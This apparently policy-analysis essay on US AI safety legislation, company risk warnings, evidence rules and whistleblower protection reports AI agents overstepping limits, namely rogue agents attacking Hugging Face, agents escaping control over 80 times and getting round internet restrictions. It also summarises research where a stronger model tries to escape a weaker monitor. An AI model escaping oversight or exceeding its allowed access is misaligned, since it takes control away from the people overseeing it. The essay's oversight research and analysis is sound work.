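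By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to show that their systems are safe. The Democrats had won control of both houses in November and would take over in January. CityNews reports that their leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and a kill switch. These would mostly require developers to disclose more and submit to inspection. Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill or whether federal law should override state laws.

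One bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The government would presumably have to establish that risk first, so it would still bear the burden of persuasion. Audits would help by giving regulators a developer's test results, so they would no longer be trying to prove a danger that only the developer can see.

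Voters seem to want more than this. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In December, the advocacy group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, for a halt to all frontier development. Sanders asked the Senate to treat AI as a national emergency. Nat Purser, who works on policy at a research institute that supports compulsory audits, was more hopeful about federal rules than she had been a year earlier because of greater public interest and pressure from state laws.

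Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats could look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Those requests do not include preventing catastrophe, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a Trump veto.

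## Whether using warnings against companies will silence them

In November 2026 four nonprofits quoted Altman and Amodei against their companies in court, and senators had already been quoting them. An executive who has watched this could sensibly decide to stop giving estimates, which is an objection to the whole argument from insiders' warnings. If a candid estimate counts as a concession, candid companies end up worse off than silent ones, and the public ends up knowing less.

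How much information would be lost depends on who stops talking. In the earlier example, an insider has a 60% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it isn't. His warning raises a legislator's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 10%, and his silence lowers it to about 3%. If fear of lawsuits cuts his chances of warning to 20% and 10%, a warning still raises her estimate to about 10%, but she will seldom hear one, and his silence lowers it only to about 4.5%.

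Fear might instead deter mainly the people who only half believe what they say. Suppose it cut the chance of a warning from 60% to 20% when the danger is real, and from 30% to 2% when it isn't. A warning would then be ten times as likely if the danger is real, and hearing one would raise her estimate to about 34%. A penalty for speaking can therefore make the remaining warnings more credible. Nobody knows whether fear would mainly silence the half-convinced people at AI companies or those who firmly believe their warnings.

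### Signs of a retreat

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded how often each developer spoke about extreme risks. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded these and other companies on ten indicators of how openly they share information.

| Company | Talk of extreme risks, late 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular, by the company and its leaders | B+ |
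| OpenAI | Occasional, and milder than before | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Rare from the company, regular from DeepMind's leaders, absent from Google's | B- |
| Meta | Rare | D+ |
| Z.ai | Rare from the company, more from its leaders | D |
| Alibaba | Rare | D |
| xAI | None from the company, frequent from Musk | D |
| DeepSeek | Growing among its researchers | D- |

The grades are one campaigning group's judgement, made with seven outside reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey. The 2025 record doesn't show a general retreat, since staff at DeepSeek and Z.ai were saying more than before. OpenAI's chief executive was the only one the institute thought had toned down his warnings.

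Altman's policy changed along with his tone. In 2023 he suggested licensing in Senate testimony, but in May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. If he had only feared being quoted, he would more likely have said less and kept the policy. A change of mind would explain both shifts, and so would OpenAI's growing commercial interests. Altman also still signed the statement on extinction in 2023, two weeks after Blumenthal read Altman's own words back to him.

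The companies' refusals at the New York City hearing in October 2026 to estimate the probability of catastrophe look more like a chill. But the figures on record, such as Shane Legg's in 2011 and Amodei's in 2025, were personal estimates, and a company that had never adopted a figure had none to withdraw. Google's Alice Friend said that no rigorous method yet exists for making a reliable estimate, according to World Journal's *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率*, and many forecasting researchers would agree with her. Anthropic was also three weeks from publishing its prospectus, a time when securities lawyers advise caution about public statements. Amodei had explained on CNN the month before the hearing why he disliked bare percentages.

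A share offering doesn't reliably silence companies, either. OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing a week after Anthropic did, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that in the same fortnight both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown. Anthropic then had to warn investors in its prospectus.

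The nonprofits' lawsuit is the best test so far. Eighteen days after they sued, Amodei published an essay asking for the power to halt dangerous models, and Altman co-wrote one about keeping people in control. Both men were still giving warnings, though by then neither was offering a probability of catastrophe.

A bigger worry is that companies will stop reporting incidents, because the public would lose far more from that than from no longer hearing their p(doom) estimates. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and he put the number in his complaint. If OpenAI volunteered that count, its lawyers now have a good reason to advise against doing so again.

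### What the law protects elsewhere

The U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence already protect people who take precautions after an accident. Under Rule 407, if a precaution would have made the accident less likely, the injured person can't use it to prove negligence or a defect. The drafters gave two reasons. The first was that a repair isn't really an admission, since careful people also learn from accidents. They quoted an English judge who mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second, which they found more impressive, was that the law shouldn't discourage people from making things safer.

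The protection covers only steps taken after the harm, and a court can still admit evidence of them for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. In a 1961 case against Boeing over a crash, the plaintiff could show that the company had later redesigned the part, because this proved that a safer design was possible. The rule covers new safety devices, changed company rules and firing an employee, but generally not reviews or studies of the accident, according to the treatise section *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*.

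After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system to catch misbehaviour sooner, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Under Rule 407, Hugging Face couldn't use the new system to prove that OpenAI had been careless in July, but it could use OpenAI's published account of the attack. So the rule would encourage AI companies to fix problems but not to disclose them. It also wouldn't cover a prediction made before any harm occurred.

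California's version is narrower still. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the rule to strict liability for defective products. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous design alone, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep one improvement out of evidence. The same reasoning weakens the objection about candour, because an AI company that hides a danger also risks lawsuits when the danger causes harm. In Texas, Rule 407 of the Rules of Evidence lets courts admit a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a buyer as proof of the defect.

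The next federal rule, Rule 408, is a closer model because it protects statements. What people say while negotiating a settlement can't be used to prove the disputed claim. Older law protected the offer but not the facts admitted along the way, and the drafters thought this made even lawyers afraid to speak freely. Congress could let developers discuss their fears with a regulator without creating evidence for future plaintiffs. The protection would have to cover only the conversation and not the underlying facts, or a company could keep a damaging test result out of court by mentioning it to an official.

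Apology laws would help much less. Most American states stop a plaintiff from using certain expressions of sympathy against a doctor or a driver. California's law protects the words "I'm so sorry about your husband", but if the driver adds "I was going too fast", that part can be used in court. Likewise, a plaintiff couldn't use an AI company's condolences to the victims of an attack on a hospital, but could use its statement that it had expected such an attack.

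Aviation regulators protect pilots who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly hit it a few weeks earlier, but TWA's pilots never learned of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA doesn't use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

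A confidential reporting scheme like aviation's would work well for near misses in AI, such as an agent that finds a way round its internet restrictions before anybody is hurt. It would work badly for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Aviation's scheme excludes accidents, and removing the company's name from a report about 700 rogue agents would not hide its identity when only a handful of companies could have been running them. But aviation does show that a country can protect candour while demanding proof of safety. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the makers of the aircraft they fly must first satisfy the FAA.

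### Requiring an estimate from everyone

If only some companies give estimates, the silent ones have an advantage, which a legislature could remove by requiring an estimate from every developer. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in May 2025 that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). He hoped that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules. He had calculated a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

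Tegmark calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have approved the first nuclear test only after learning that it was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The Guardian gives Compton's limit as slightly less than one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Tegmark and his students, gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. The physicists who studied the question at Los Alamos concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it. Other physicists could check that argument, which they could not have done with a percentage alone.

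Engels and colleagues tried to measure something similar for AI. They treated supervision as a contest between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini" trying to escape, and had language models play both sides in four games. In one, an AI at a fictional company tried to break out while another model monitored it and a third decided what happened. They rated the models with Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A 400-point lead makes a player ten times as likely to win as to lose.

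They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the AI had a 400-point lead in general ability and was overseen through a chain of intermediate supervisors, each checking a slightly stronger one. The estimates were 9.4% in the escape game, 10.0% when the Guard had to spot malicious code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in a debate. The debate result is also poor, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

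The chance of failure is therefore from 48% to 91%, depending on the game. Tegmark's 90% is near the top of that range. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one. In 12% of the escape game's transcripts, the referee model invented a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate. The researchers wanted others to repeat the exercise in more realistic settings before using it to estimate the real risk.

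Their most useful idea for a regulator is that the risk recurs. If each new generation of AI has a probability *p* of escaping control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, that chance falls to one half after about 6.6 generations, which is 3.3 years if companies build a new generation every six months and 6.6 years if they build one a year. A company would therefore have to report both how large the risk is and how often it takes it.

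### Who would check the figure

Securities law shows the limits of a compulsory warning that no one checks. Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI* reports an interview in which Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, called Anthropic's extinction warning "an unusual type of disclosure" and said that his staff pose "good questions" to draw out what investors need. Those staff can ask a company to explain itself, but they can't test a model. The resulting disclosure was carefully hedged boilerplate that gave no probability.

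Outside evaluators could do better if they had enough access. Anthropic has agreed to give the nonprofit METR "employee-like access", but not to the internal designs of its models. METR also says that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

A regulator can check a developer's forecasts of smaller events, though not its forecast of extinction. It could ask each developer how likely its agents are to reach an outside system during a test campaign. Suppose a company says 1%, runs 20 campaigns, and its agents reach an outside system in two of them. If the estimate were right and the campaigns were independent, there would be only about a 1.7% chance of two or more such campaigns, so the regulator would have good reason to distrust the company's other numbers. Lawyers would find it hard to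 answer such a question with boilerplate, particularly if the company also had to explain every change from the previous year's answer.

Requiring companies to estimate the risk of catastrophe would keep them from benefiting by staying silent, but it would also give them a reason to submit low numbers. If a law banned any model with an estimated risk above 1%, companies would probably submit estimates just below that, so permission to go ahead shouldn't depend on the estimate alone. A legislature could also require companies to let an outsider survey their technical staff anonymously and publish the median and range of their estimates, which executives would find harder to adjust.

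American courts might object to the requirement. They are much more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose uncontroversial facts than of laws that make them state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. An estimate of the probability of human extinction is a controversial opinion, so a law that asked for facts instead, such as counts of escapes and test results, would be more likely to survive in court. It would also be more useful.

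### Employees who speak out

Employees can keep talking after their companies go quiet, so it matters what happens to those who do. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Its security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said that talking to METR was his job.

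OpenAI said the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The researchers feared that their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement at the company (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both could be. Someone who sends an outsider a secret design because it would make models harder to monitor is both leaking and raising a safety concern.

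Whistleblower laws usually address the risk of silencing employees by protecting disclosures to particular people. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Hubinger's job might qualify him for protection, but the law wouldn't cover a post on X. Coxon worked on pretraining and probably wouldn't have qualified. The law would be more useful if it covered every employee and named an agency that could receive technical secrets.

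Money also affects whether employees speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares to keep his right to criticise OpenAI. New York City's council is considering rewarding whistleblowers with a share of companies' fines, but World Journal reports that the maximum fine under the council's main AI bill would be $25,000 per violation. A 30% share of that would be $7,500, so a large reward would require many violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of penalties above $1 million, so a whistleblower would get at least $10 million from a $100 million penalty. Anthropic's employees can use that scheme if the company misleads its shareholders, but misleading the public about safety doesn't always mislead shareholders.

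### Silence under a different burden

A law that applied only to companies whose leaders had admitted a danger would give every leader a reason to stay silent. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing the duty on what a model can do, so that it also binds developers who say nothing.

A company that withholds its estimates and test results makes a regulator's job harder if the regulator has to prove danger, but it can't proceed if it has to show safety itself. The objection about candour is therefore strongest against using warnings in damages suits, and weakest against the rule that advocates want, which would require companies to show safety.

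Advocates still need evidence to get such a law passed, so silence from companies could hurt them. They can manage without new catastrophe estimates, because the old ones are on record and incidents have influenced legislators more. But they would struggle without incident reports, and until a law makes those compulsory, they have more to gain from protecting a company that reports 80 escapes than from using that number against it.
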